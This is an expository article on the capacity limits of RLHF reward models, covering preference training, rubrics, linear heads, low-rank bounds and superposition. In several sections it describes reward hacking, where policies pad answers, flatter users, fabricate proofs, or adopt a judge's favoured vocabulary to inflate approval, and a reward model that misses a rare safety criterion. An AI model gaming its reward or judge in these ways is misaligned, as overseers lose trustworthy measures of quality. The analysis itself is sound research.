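# Capacity limits of reward models: evaluation criteria and the dimensions that represent them

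## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use it late in a language model's training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns its standard of quality from human judgments. Lambert's *Lecture 2* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, the game or physical world that returns points to an agent, except that developers fit the reward model to data.

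People judge a response on many criteria at once, including whether it is correct, safe, clear, complete, polite and the right length. A reward model has a limited number of internal dimensions to represent these criteria, and it usually outputs a single number. Whether the reward must go wrong when there are many criteria and too few dimensions depends a good deal on what counts as a dimension, which can mean at least three things.

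### Learning from comparisons and ratings

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and that choice is the training example.

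To turn choices into scores, developers assume a simple statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Suppose the reward model currently gives the first sky response 2.0 and the second 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 to a probability of 0.82 that a judge prefers the first. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences matter, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

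Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.70 if the annotator chose the second. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the same probability, 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most. The standard test after training is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting half.

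The label does not record why the annotator preferred one response. The first sky response is both more precise and more formal than the second, so the comparison is equally good evidence for rewarding either quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry training in general because the model has to infer which qualities mattered, and how much, from statistical patterns across many similar pairs.

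The alternative is absolute ratings, where an annotator sees one response and gives it, say, 4 out of 5. A developer can then train the model to predict the rating directly by penalising the squared difference between score and rating. This fixes the level of the scores as well as their differences, and it extends easily to separate ratings for separate qualities. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some methods combine pairs and ratings. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before computing the loss, and the margin can be the gap between two ratings. If annotators had rated the sky responses 5 and 2, the margin would be 3, and the score difference of 1.5 that looked satisfactory above would incur a loss of 1.70. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

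### Reward hacking, and the turn to rubrics

A reward model can rank ordinary responses well and still be a poor optimisation target. Suppose the longer response in the training pairs usually won because it explained more. The reward model may then have learned to reward length. A policy trained to maximise that reward will learn to pad its answers, because padding is easier than explaining, and its scores will rise while its answers get worse. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score from the reward model without the quality the score was meant to measure. Flattering the user is another common form.

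Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put it in terms of a gap. Let r* be what the developers actually want and r̃ the proxy they can compute. The policy maximises r̃, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as, and hacking occurs when this moves it towards responses with high r̃ and low r*. Strong optimisation makes this likelier, because it carries the policy to kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where nothing held the two together. (Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, by Skalse and colleagues, on which optimising the proxy must lower the expected true reward.)

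They attribute reward hacking to the evaluator compressing a rich set of human criteria, so that very different responses get the same score. They give three causes for the compression: limited model capacity, checks that look only at whether the final outcome is right, and limited context windows. Only the first concerns the number of dimensions, so an instance of reward hacking is by itself weak evidence that a reward model was too small for its criteria.

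Partly because of hacking, some developers have moved away from learned scalar reward models and towards rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Other developers still use learned reward models alongside other methods. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, and describes the last as efficient and low in variance but easier to hack. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) use a rubric judge for instruction following and leave the preference reward for open-ended quality to the final stage, where they consider hacking a real risk.

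Rubric-based scoring still reduces a response to a single number. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores a response by the weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts. If three items have weights 3, 2 and 1, a response that fails only the second gets 4/6, or 0.67. Training against a rubric can also still lead to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a setting in which judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that scalar rewards fail in principle, citing a result that for any fixed finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set misses entirely. But as they state it, the result counts against a fixed rubric at least as much as against a scalar.

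### From text to score

A learned reward model first splits the prompt and the sky response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector, drawing on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the final token's vector serves as a summary of the prompt and response together. This vector is called the hidden state, and d is its width.

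A head then turns the hidden state h into a score. In the standard design it is linear, which means that it multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b.

If a hidden state of width three is (0.4, −1.2, 2.0), the weights are (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.2, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. Adding (1, −2, 0) to the hidden state leaves the score at 1.2, because the first change adds 1 to the score and the second subtracts 1. With a single linear head on a state of width d, there are always d − 1 independent directions like this, along which two responses can differ without affecting the reward.

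The design hardly changes with model size. *CRISP* (2026) puts a linear head on language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts one on a model of 72 billion. In *CRISP*, training adjusts the whole network along with the head, so any argument about capacity has to consider that training can change what the hidden state represents.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ran about 695 preference pairs through Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and one output. Nadaf applied the final head to the vector after each layer to measure the score gap between the better and worse responses. On average, the gap reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through the layers. Since every layer adds to the vector, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. But when Nadaf swapped components between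 the two responses, the ones with large contributions were not the ones that changed the score most (the mean rank correlation was −0.26), so reading a direction off the weights does not establish what the network relies on.

### Criteria, and three counts of dimension

A criterion is one respect in which people judge a response. Mathematically, it is a function c(x, y) that assigns a number to each response y to a prompt x. Word count is a criterion, and so is a function that returns 1 if the stated physics is right and 0 if it is wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) similarly represents a rubric as a set of criteria c₁ to c_K, with the reward a weighted sum of the scores on each. Two criteria are distinct if they give different numbers to some responses, so "helpful" and "useful" may well name the same criterion.

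Suppose there are N criteria. The criteria-to-dimension ratio is N divided by the number of dimensions, and there are three places to count them.

The architecture of a reward model fixes the width of its hidden state. When the model processes real responses, its hidden states can vary along far fewer directions than that width, and the number of directions depends on the data as well as on the network. A standard reward model has one output, while a multi-objective reward model has several because it uses a separate head for each criterion.

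ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model, has nineteen criteria and a width of 4,096, so its ratio of criteria to dimensions is 19/4096, or about 0.005. If all nineteen criteria shared a single output, the ratio there would be 19/1. With a separate head for each criterion, it is 19/19 at the heads and 19/1 after the scores are combined into one reward. If we count only the directions along which hidden states vary, the ratio could be below or above one. For example, it would be 0.38 with 50 directions and 1.9 with 10, though both counts are arbitrary.

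The claim that nineteen criteria are too many could therefore be about any of these, and it is absurd for one of them and at least arguable for another. Even a ratio of 19 doesn't prove damage, because if what people want is a fixed weighted sum of nineteen criteria, one number can represent that sum without error.

### Rank, covariance and eigenvalues

Counting the directions in use requires three ideas from linear algebra, and an example with two criteria can illustrate them. Suppose annotators rate four responses 5, 4, 2 and 1 for correctness, and 4, 5, 1 and 2 for thoroughness. The mean rating for each criterion is 3.

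The variance of a criterion is the average squared distance from its mean, which here is 2.5 for each criterion. The covariance of the two is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when responses that are high on one criterion tend to be high on the other, and here it is 2. When plotted, the four responses form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. The covariance matrix is the table that holds the two variances and the covariance. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's own axes, 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it. Its rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

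Other thoroughness ratings, with correctness as before, give a different picture:

| Thoroughness ratings | Covariance | Eigenvalues | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 (same as correctness) | 2.5 | 5 and 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2 (similar) | 2 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 4, 1, 5, 2 (unrelated) | 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2 |

Rank ignores the sizes of the eigenvalues. The last two rows both have rank 2, although in the middle row nine tenths of the variation lies along a single line. Measures of effective dimension take those sizes into account, and would give the middle row a value between 1 and 2. The same calculation works on hidden states, where a width of 4,096 gives 4,096 eigenvalues. It also works on the outputs of several linear heads, where the rank of the scores cannot exceed the number of heads.

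A direction with a small eigenvalue may be noise, but it can also capture a real difference between responses. In the middle row, the response rated 5 for correctness and 4 for thoroughness differs from the response rated 4 and 5 only along the direction with a tenth of the variation, so a choice between the two depends on that direction alone.

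## The argument that few dimensions cannot hold many criteria

Two papers from 2026 come close to arguing that a reward model with too few dimensions must go wrong. Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking to compression. In their example, a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same compressed score. Since fabricating a proof is easier, a policy optimized to raise its score will drift towards fabrication.

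Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, define an evaluation's incompleteness as (N − K)/N, where N is the number of quality dimensions and K is the number the evaluation covers. Their model predicts that a policy will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

Neither paper is specifically about the width of a hidden state. Wang and Huang's K counts the qualities that an evaluation covers, and a reward model with thousands of dimensions can still have a small K if its training data never distinguished the rest. An argument about the dimensions themselves needs five premises:

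1. People judge responses by many criteria.
2. These criteria vary independently of each other.
3. The reward model's representation has fewer dimensions than there are criteria.
4. The heads read their scores from the representation linearly.
5. A good reward needs every one of the criteria.

Premises 1 to 4 imply, by basic linear algebra, that some of the scores are wrong. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that the reward is wrong too.

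### Why linear scores run out

The hidden states of n responses form a matrix H with n rows and d columns, and the weights of N linear heads form a matrix W with d rows and N columns. Apart from the constant that each head adds, the scores are the product HW, which has one row per response and one column per criterion. Every column of HW is a weighted sum of the same d columns of H, so the rank of HW is at most d, however many heads there are.

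Suppose the width is 2 and there are three linear heads, for correctness, safety and clarity. If the correctness head reads the first coordinate and the safety head reads the second, the clarity score has to be a weighted sum of the two. Any two responses that tie on correctness and safety must then tie on clarity, even if one is lucid and the other is unreadable. Making the earlier layers more sophisticated doesn't remove this constraint, because the clarity head still receives only two numbers and can only weight and add them.

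Eckart and Young published the theorem that says how much error this forces in 1936. Let the eigenvalues of the criteria's covariance matrix be λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N. If N scores come linearly from d dimensions, the smallest possible squared error, summed over the criteria and averaged over responses, is

λ_{d+1} + λ_{d+2} + … + λ_N.

The proof treats each response as a point in N-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each criterion. The scores that d numbers can produce all lie on a flat d-dimensional surface, and the best approximation to a response's scores is the nearest point on that surface. The error is smallest when the surface passes through the mean. The surface then captures a variance of p₁λ₁ + … + p_Nλ_N, where pᵢ measures how far the i-th axis of the cloud of points lies within the surface, from 0 (perpendicular to it) to 1 (entirely inside). The pᵢ always add up to d, so the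 surface captures the most variance when it contains the axes with the d largest eigenvalues. The error is then the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

If the criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, all the eigenvalues are equal and the lost share is 1 − d/N, which is Wang and Huang's incompleteness with d in place of K. For the same N and d, any correlation between the criteria, or any inequality in their variances, makes the unavoidable loss a smaller share of the total. The ratio of criteria to dimensions therefore sets an upper limit on the share that a well-chosen representation loses, and the eigenvalues determine how far below that limit the loss falls.

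### Six criteria in two dimensions

Suppose the six criteria are correctness, completeness, relevance, politeness, warmth and patience, each with a variance of 1, and the hidden state has two dimensions. If the criteria are uncorrelated, two dimensions can keep at most 2 of the 6 units of variance, or one third.

Now suppose that any two of the first three criteria have a correlation of 0.9, that the same is true of the last three, and that the two blocks are uncorrelated with each other. Each block has one eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, for the average of its three criteria, and two eigenvalues of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, for differences among them. Two dimensions can hold the two averages, which account for 5.6 of the 6 units of variance.

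| Correlation within each block of three | Eigenvalues | Variance kept by two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | six of 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | two of 2, four of 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | two of 2.8, four of 0.1 | 93% |

The ratio of criteria to width is 3 in every row, so the ratio alone does not determine whether a reward model loses two thirds of the variance or one fifteenth. In the bottom row, the model loses the differences between criteria in the same block, so a response that is correct but incomplete gets the same scores as one that is complete but incorrect if their block averages match.

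### A rare criterion drops out first

Suppose we add a seventh criterion, safety, which is 0 for responses that give dangerous instructions and 1 for all others. If one response in a hundred fails it, independently of the other six criteria, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, far below the next smallest eigenvalue of 0.1.

The best two-dimensional summary of the seven criteria omits safety, yet the share of variance lost rises only from 6.7% to 6.8%. Widening the hidden state doesn't fix this until it reaches seven dimensions. The best six-dimensional summary keeps 99.8% of the variance but still gives every response the same safety score.

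Accuracy on pairs would barely reveal this either. Two responses drawn at random differ in safety about 2% of the time. Suppose the safer response should win in all of those pairs, and a reward model that ignores safety gets half of them right by chance. Its accuracy then falls by one percentage point. But a policy trained on its scores can give dangerous instructions without lowering its score, and it scores higher if the dangerous answer is also the more complete one.

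This version of the capacity argument should worry developers most, but it depends on a choice of units. If a safety failure lowers the score by 20 points instead of 1, the variance of the safety criterion rises 400 times, to 3.96. Safety then has the largest eigenvalue and takes one of the two dimensions, and a block of three other criteria is dropped instead. Developers can make this choice through the rating scale or the weight they give safety errors during training. Most reward models also learn from comparisons, as described above, and don't minimise a total squared error over a list of criteria. The theorem gives the minimum error and identifies what can be dropped with the least added error, but it doesn't predict what a given training run will drop.

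### Are the criteria independent?

Lists of criteria tend to be repetitive. *ARCO* (2026) trains language model agents with criteria that another model writes for each step. One experiment, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, varies the number of criteria per step from one to nine and groups them by similarity of wording. At nine per step, the criteria covered only about three distinct themes on average, and some were exact copies. The trained agent also did best with three criteria per step (42.80% of answers matched exactly). The nine criteria are clearly not all independent, although similar wording does not guarantee correlated scores, since two criteria about evidence could still disagree about a particular response.

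A more ambitious objection is that human values have few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution made motivation pass through a few narrow channels, so behaviour depends on a small number k of variables, even if the things people respond to are far more varied. If that is right, the eigenvalues of human criteria fall off quickly, and a representation with few dimensions loses little information.

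The post's main argument is about how much data it takes to learn someone's values by watching them. It relies on a bound by Abbeel and Ng, on which m demonstrations are enough if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features that the reward depends on, γ sets how far ahead the demonstrator looks, ε is the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a thousand features call for about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features for about 120 million, nearly 200 times fewer. The post concludes that learning human values is feasible only if they pass through a bottleneck.

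The bound can't support that conclusion, because it only gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient. A better method might need far fewer. Even if 21 billion were the minimum, that would make low-dimensional values convenient for AI developers, but it wouldn't be evidence that people have them. The post's proposed test is more useful. If values have about ten dimensions, a model that learns from someone's answers to questions about values should improve little after roughly 150 comparisons. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* reports no results from such a test.

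The comments under the post contain a better argument than the post. One commenter notes that training a language model on bad code can also make it give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and that one or a few directions in its internal state often control the whole change. The commenter takes this as a sign that morality occupies very few dimensions. Another replies that a model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain an elephant to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains the concept.

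The reply seems right, and it weakens both the capacity argument and the case for simple values. Even an extremely complicated criterion can need just one dimension of the hidden state, because the complexity is in the weights of the layers that compute it. So people who think human values are intricate have no particular reason to expect a shortage of dimensions unless they can also show that there are many separate criteria.

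### Does a good reward need all of them?

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that compression doesn't prove that hacking will occur, because a single score can preserve exactly the ordering a task needs. In Wahi's simplest case, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but choosing the highest-scoring of many responses never systematically lowers quality. Optimization does damage only if the evaluator omits or misjudges something and the policy can find responses that exploit this.

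An AI judge can also reward the wrong thing without any shortage of dimensions. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the judge's approval rate for a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. It would be odd to blame the judge's error on a lack of dimensions to represent the right criterion.

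A reward needs only one dimension if people want a fixed weighted sum of the criteria. One dimension can still be enough if the weights depend on the prompt, for example if safety counts for more in medical questions. The network reads the prompt along with the response, so it can apply the appropriate weights before the final layer. Differences between people are harder to represent with one dimension, because the same prompt and response should then get different scores for different people.

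LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, is a method for this situation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives its formula for the reward of a user u:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here e(x, y) is the hidden state, V holds K directions that all users share, and w_u holds user u's K weights. By the same reasoning as for heads, the rewards of a million users span at most K dimensions. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), fitting a new annotator means learning only K weights, which takes very few comparisons. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) also assumes a low-rank structure, and cites earlier findings that a few hidden factors often determine how preferences vary.

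LoRe's success with a small K suggests that a model needs to represent few different rewards, but it leaves open how many criteria go into each. If everyone weighed the same nineteen independent criteria in the same way, K would be 1, and a reward that ignored any of the nineteen would still be wrong.

Some experiments test more directly how many criteria it takes to judge a response. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a reward model for images and text that has 21 heads and selects the relevant criteria for each input. It performed best with three criteria active at a time, and the authors attribute the decline beyond three to noise from irrelevant criteria. All 21 are still useful if different inputs need different sets of three, so the result is evidence against applying every criterion to every input, but it is little evidence on whether any of them could be removed.

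In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), accuracy at judging pairs was 69.8% with one criterion and 74.4% with twenty. The first criterion evidently accounts for most of that accuracy. But increasing the number from one to five added only 0.4 percentage points, while increasing it from five to twenty added 4.2, so the later criteria did not just repeat the earlier ones. Both experiments report averages, which the rare safety criterion above would hardly affect.

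### Rewards that every list misses

All of this assumes that we know the criteria. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a theorem about the ones that are missing from the list. CARMO is a method in which a language model writes new criteria for each prompt before scoring the response, and the theorem is part of the case against fixed lists. Take any finite set of criteria c₁, …, c_n. Then there is a true reward R, which varies between responses, such that

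min E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − α_n c_n − β)²] = Var(R),

where the minimum is over all choices of the weights α and the constant β. In words, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts R any better than guessing its average every time.

To prove it, we treat every function of a prompt and response as a vector, and call two vectors perpendicular if the average of their product is zero. The n criteria and the constant span at most n + 1 dimensions. There are far more than n + 1 possible responses, so some nonzero vector R is perpendicular to the constant and all the criteria.

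In the earlier example, the four responses had ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 for correctness and unrelated ratings of 4, 1, 5 and 2 for thoroughness. The reward that both criteria miss is 1, −1, −1, 1 (or any multiple of it). It ranks the first response, with ratings of 5 and 4, level with the last, with ratings of 1 and 2, and ranks the middle two below them. Probably no one would want this ranking. This R is half the product of the two ratings after subtracting their means, so a rule that multiplied the criteria in this way instead of adding them would recover it exactly.

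The theorem is true, but it has almost no bearing on whether a reward model has enough dimensions. It holds for one criterion and for a million, so it can't be used to tell whether a list is long enough. The proof constructs R from the list so that the list fails to capture it, and nothing connects that R to what people want. To make an argument about actual preferences, one would have to measure how much of the variation in human judgments a given list fails to predict. The theorem also applies to CARMO, because its final score is a function of the prompt and response, so there are rewards perpendicular to that score too. Gupta and colleagues offer their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and say that the theorems don't refute such methods in complex real settings.

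Their other main theorem is closer to a capacity argument. It shows that a linear reward model with n relevant attributes has a strictly smaller error than one with n attributes of which some are spurious. The proof assumes that each relevant attribute adds something to the others. If two relevant attributes are near copies, replacing one of them with a useless attribute barely increases the error. So this result, too, depends largely on the criteria being independent.

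### Is the hidden state too small?

The premise that dimensions are scarce is false for ArmoRM if it refers to width. The model has nineteen criteria, and the rank bound would constrain it only if it had more than 4,096 independent ones.

Evaluating AI agents might require more criteria than a reward model has dimensions. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and that each interacting pair of tools adds another. If every pair interacts, 91 tools give 91 + 4,095 = 4,186 dimensions of quality, just over the width of ArmoRM's hidden state. But these are assumed ways that an agent's work could in principle go well or badly, and it is unlikely that anyone would collect ratings for all of them.

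A defender of the argument can reply that the hidden states may vary along far fewer directions than their width allows. This can be measured, but a low count would not by itself show a lack of room, since it could also result from training on too few independent targets. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) reports an experiment on world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment behaves. The environment had four underlying quantities that the network could usefully encode. When the training target was one fixed weighted sum of the four, the network's internal state encoded one direction. The number of encoded directions rose as the experimenters raised the number of independent targets from one to four. It did not rise when they gave the single target more weight in training, and shuffling the targets eliminated the increase.

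If reward models behave the same way, one trained on a single overall preference may leave most criteria out of its hidden state because nothing in the training separates them, and widening the hidden state would not help. The parallel is only suggestive, because the experiment used a small artificial environment and a language model has already learned a great deal from text before reward training begins.

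The remaining premise is that the heads are linear, which is true by design for standard reward models. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses this linearity to treat a human preference as a direction in d-dimensional space, since the reward is a weighted sum of d features. The premise matters because the rank bound limits only what a linear head can read, and a representation may contain more. For example, one number can store two ratings from 1 to 5 as its digits, so that 54 means 5 for correctness and 4 for thoroughness. A head that can separate the digits recovers both ratings exactly, but a linear head can only rescale the number and add a constant, so it can't recover both.

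Storing two ratings in the digits of one number is fragile, because a small error in the number can change the second rating completely. But linear heads can also handle more criteria than dimensions if the criteria's directions overlap only slightly and few criteria matter for any one response.

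## Fitting more criteria than dimensions

A single number can store two ratings by alternating their digits. If a response scores 0.738 for clarity and 0.251 for safety, taking a digit from each in turn gives 0.723581, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both scores. With nineteen criteria, the rule takes one digit from each score before returning to the first. A single real number can therefore store scores for any number of criteria to any accuracy, so having fewer dimensions than criteria doesn't by itself force a model to lose information.

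Computers store numbers with limited precision, however, which limits capacity. Suppose d coordinates each lie between −R and R, and two values of a coordinate count as different only when they are at least δ apart. The coordinates can then distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ cases (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A 16-bit number, a common format in language models, has 65,536 possible values, so three of them have 281 trillion combinations, compared with 19 trillion for nineteen ratings from 1 to 5. By this count, ArmoRM's 4,096 coordinates could hold more than a thousand sets of nineteen such ratings.

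Reading the ratings back is the harder part, because the digits are fragile and a linear head can't separate them.

Shi and colleagues give a less fragile code that has the same problem with linear heads. Suppose that dangerous instructions and invented citations each occur in 1% of responses, independently. A one-dimensional hidden state is 1 if a response has only the dangerous instructions, −1 if it has only the invented citation, and 0 otherwise. A nonlinear decoder can interpret positive values as dangerous instructions and negative values as an invented citation. It is wrong only when both faults occur and cancel out, which happens in one response out of 10,000, and it explains 99% of the variance of each fault. The best linear decoder explains 50% of the variance, however rare the faults are.

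The linear decoder is worse for computing a reward than that 50% suggests. Its danger score is a constant plus half the hidden state, and its invention score is a constant minus half the hidden state. If both scores are subtracted from the reward with equal weight, the hidden-state terms cancel and every response gets the same reward.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model of it, each criterion i has a direction wᵢ of length 1, and the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value fᵢ of its criterion. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, wᵢ · wⱼ, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. A linear head that uses wᵢ as its weights outputs

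fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The sum is the interference, the error that the other criteria cause in this one's score. With at most d criteria, all the directions can be perpendicular and the interference is zero. With more than d, some must overlap, and Welch proved in 1974 that the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least

√[(N − d) / (d(N − 1))].

This follows from the N × N table of overlaps between all N directions. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those d eigenvalues all equal N/d, so it is at least N²/d. This sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. The diagonal contributes N, so the squares of the other N(N − 1) entries add up to at least N²/d − N. Dividing this by N(N − 1) gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap between different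 directions, and the largest overlap must be at least the square root of that bound.

| Criteria | Dimensions | Largest overlap is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 |

These are minimums, and real arrangements can be worse. But a space as wide as ArmoRM's has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. If we draw 20,000 directions at random in 4,096 dimensions, a standard probability estimate gives about a 97% chance that no two overlap by more than 0.1. The number of directions that can fit without exceeding a fixed overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

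Combinations of features can be indistinguishable even when the overlap between each pair of directions is small. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. Suppose the three features are dangerous instructions, invented citations and insults, each with a severity of zero or more. If a response has only one fault, of severity t, the head for that fault outputs t and the other two output −t/2. Replacing negative outputs with zero then recovers all three severities exactly. But if a response has all three faults to the same degree, their contributions cancel, so its hidden state is the same as that of a faultless response and no decoder can tell the two apart.

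### Criteria that apply to every response

Interference depends on how many criteria have nonzero values at once. Suppose there are 100 criteria whose directions are spread as evenly as possible. Each is +1 or −1 when it applies to a response and 0 when it doesn't, independently of the others. If a criterion applies with probability p, the interference in each score has a variance of p(N − d)/d. Its typical size is the square root of that:

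| Dimensions | All 100 criteria apply | Two apply on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The true value of an applicable criterion has a magnitude of 1. When every criterion applies, the errors are three times as large as this value with ten dimensions and equally large with fifty. When only two criteria apply, the errors are small by comparison, particularly with fifty dimensions.

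This is compatible with the Eckart–Young theorem, by which linear scores for N uncorrelated criteria of equal variance lose at least 1 − d/N of the variance in d dimensions, however sparse the criteria are. A criterion that applies to 2% of responses is zero for the other 98%, where a linear head still outputs small errors. Together, these errors are as large a share of the criterion's variance as they would be if it applied more often, because a sparse criterion also has less variance. With fifty dimensions, setting every output below 0.5 in absolute value to zero would remove nearly all of these errors. A linear head has no such cut-off, so the small errors of a hundred heads all enter the reward.

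Sparsity helps linear heads more when each score only has to be accurate to within a set error. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg and colleagues for a single linear decoder that must keep every error below a fixed tolerance whenever at most k of N features are nonzero. The width it needs grows almost as the square of k, but only with the logarithm of N. A decoder that searches for the nonzero features needs a width of roughly k log(N/k). Going from three relevant criteria to thirty therefore multiplies the width by about 100 for a linear decoder and by less than 10 for one that searches.

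Many criteria for judging responses are not sparse. Clarity and relevance, for example, matter for nearly all prompts, while correct dosage matters for few. Adding a thousand specialised safety checks may therefore use less capacity than adding fifty general qualities of style, if the general qualities are independent.

Training may not find a good arrangement even when one exists, but according to a survey by Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues found triangles like the one above in small trained networks, along with pentagons and tetrahedra. The survey also describes a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues, in which features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is high for a feature that is usually close to its mean but occasionally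 far from it. The safety criterion that one response in a hundred fails has a kurtosis of about 98, so it could share a dimension. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a kurtosis of 1.7, so in this model such a criterion gets a whole dimension or none.

Overlap can also be useful. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. If warmth and politeness have similar directions, the warmth head partly measures politeness, which may accurately reflect how people use the two words.

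### Correct signs instead of correct scores

So far the aim has been to recover each criterion's value. Someone who only wants to know which responses fail which criteria can settle for less. Imagine a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each response, with +1 where the criterion flags the response and −1 elsewhere. The sign rank of this table is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. Since N linear heads on d dimensions produce a table of rank at most d, the sign rank is the width they need for all the signs to be right. (Letting each head add a constant saves at most one dimension.)

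Linear heads can need far fewer dimensions if they only have to get the signs right. Suppose each of 100 criteria flags a different one of 100 responses. Heads that output exactly 1 for a flagged response and 0 for the others need 99 dimensions, even with constants. Two dimensions and a constant are enough to get the signs right, because the responses can be spaced evenly around a circle, where a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. The sign rank is 3, and it would still be 3 with a million criteria and a million responses.

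But the points on the circle are close together. Before the constant is added, the flagged response scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so the line has to pass through a gap of 0.002.

### The debate over retrieval

Sign rank is now central to a dispute about search systems. In embedding-based retrieval, a network turns each document and each query into a vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered the table that records which documents are relevant to which queries. They showed that the dimension needed to rank every query's relevant documents first is either the table's sign rank or one less. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so any fixed dimension is too small for some tables.

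They also tested how many documents it takes to reach the limit. They removed the network and optimised the vectors directly, requiring a query vector for every possible pair of documents. For each dimension, they added documents until the optimisation failed, then fitted a cubic curve to the results. Extrapolating the curve gives a limit of 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

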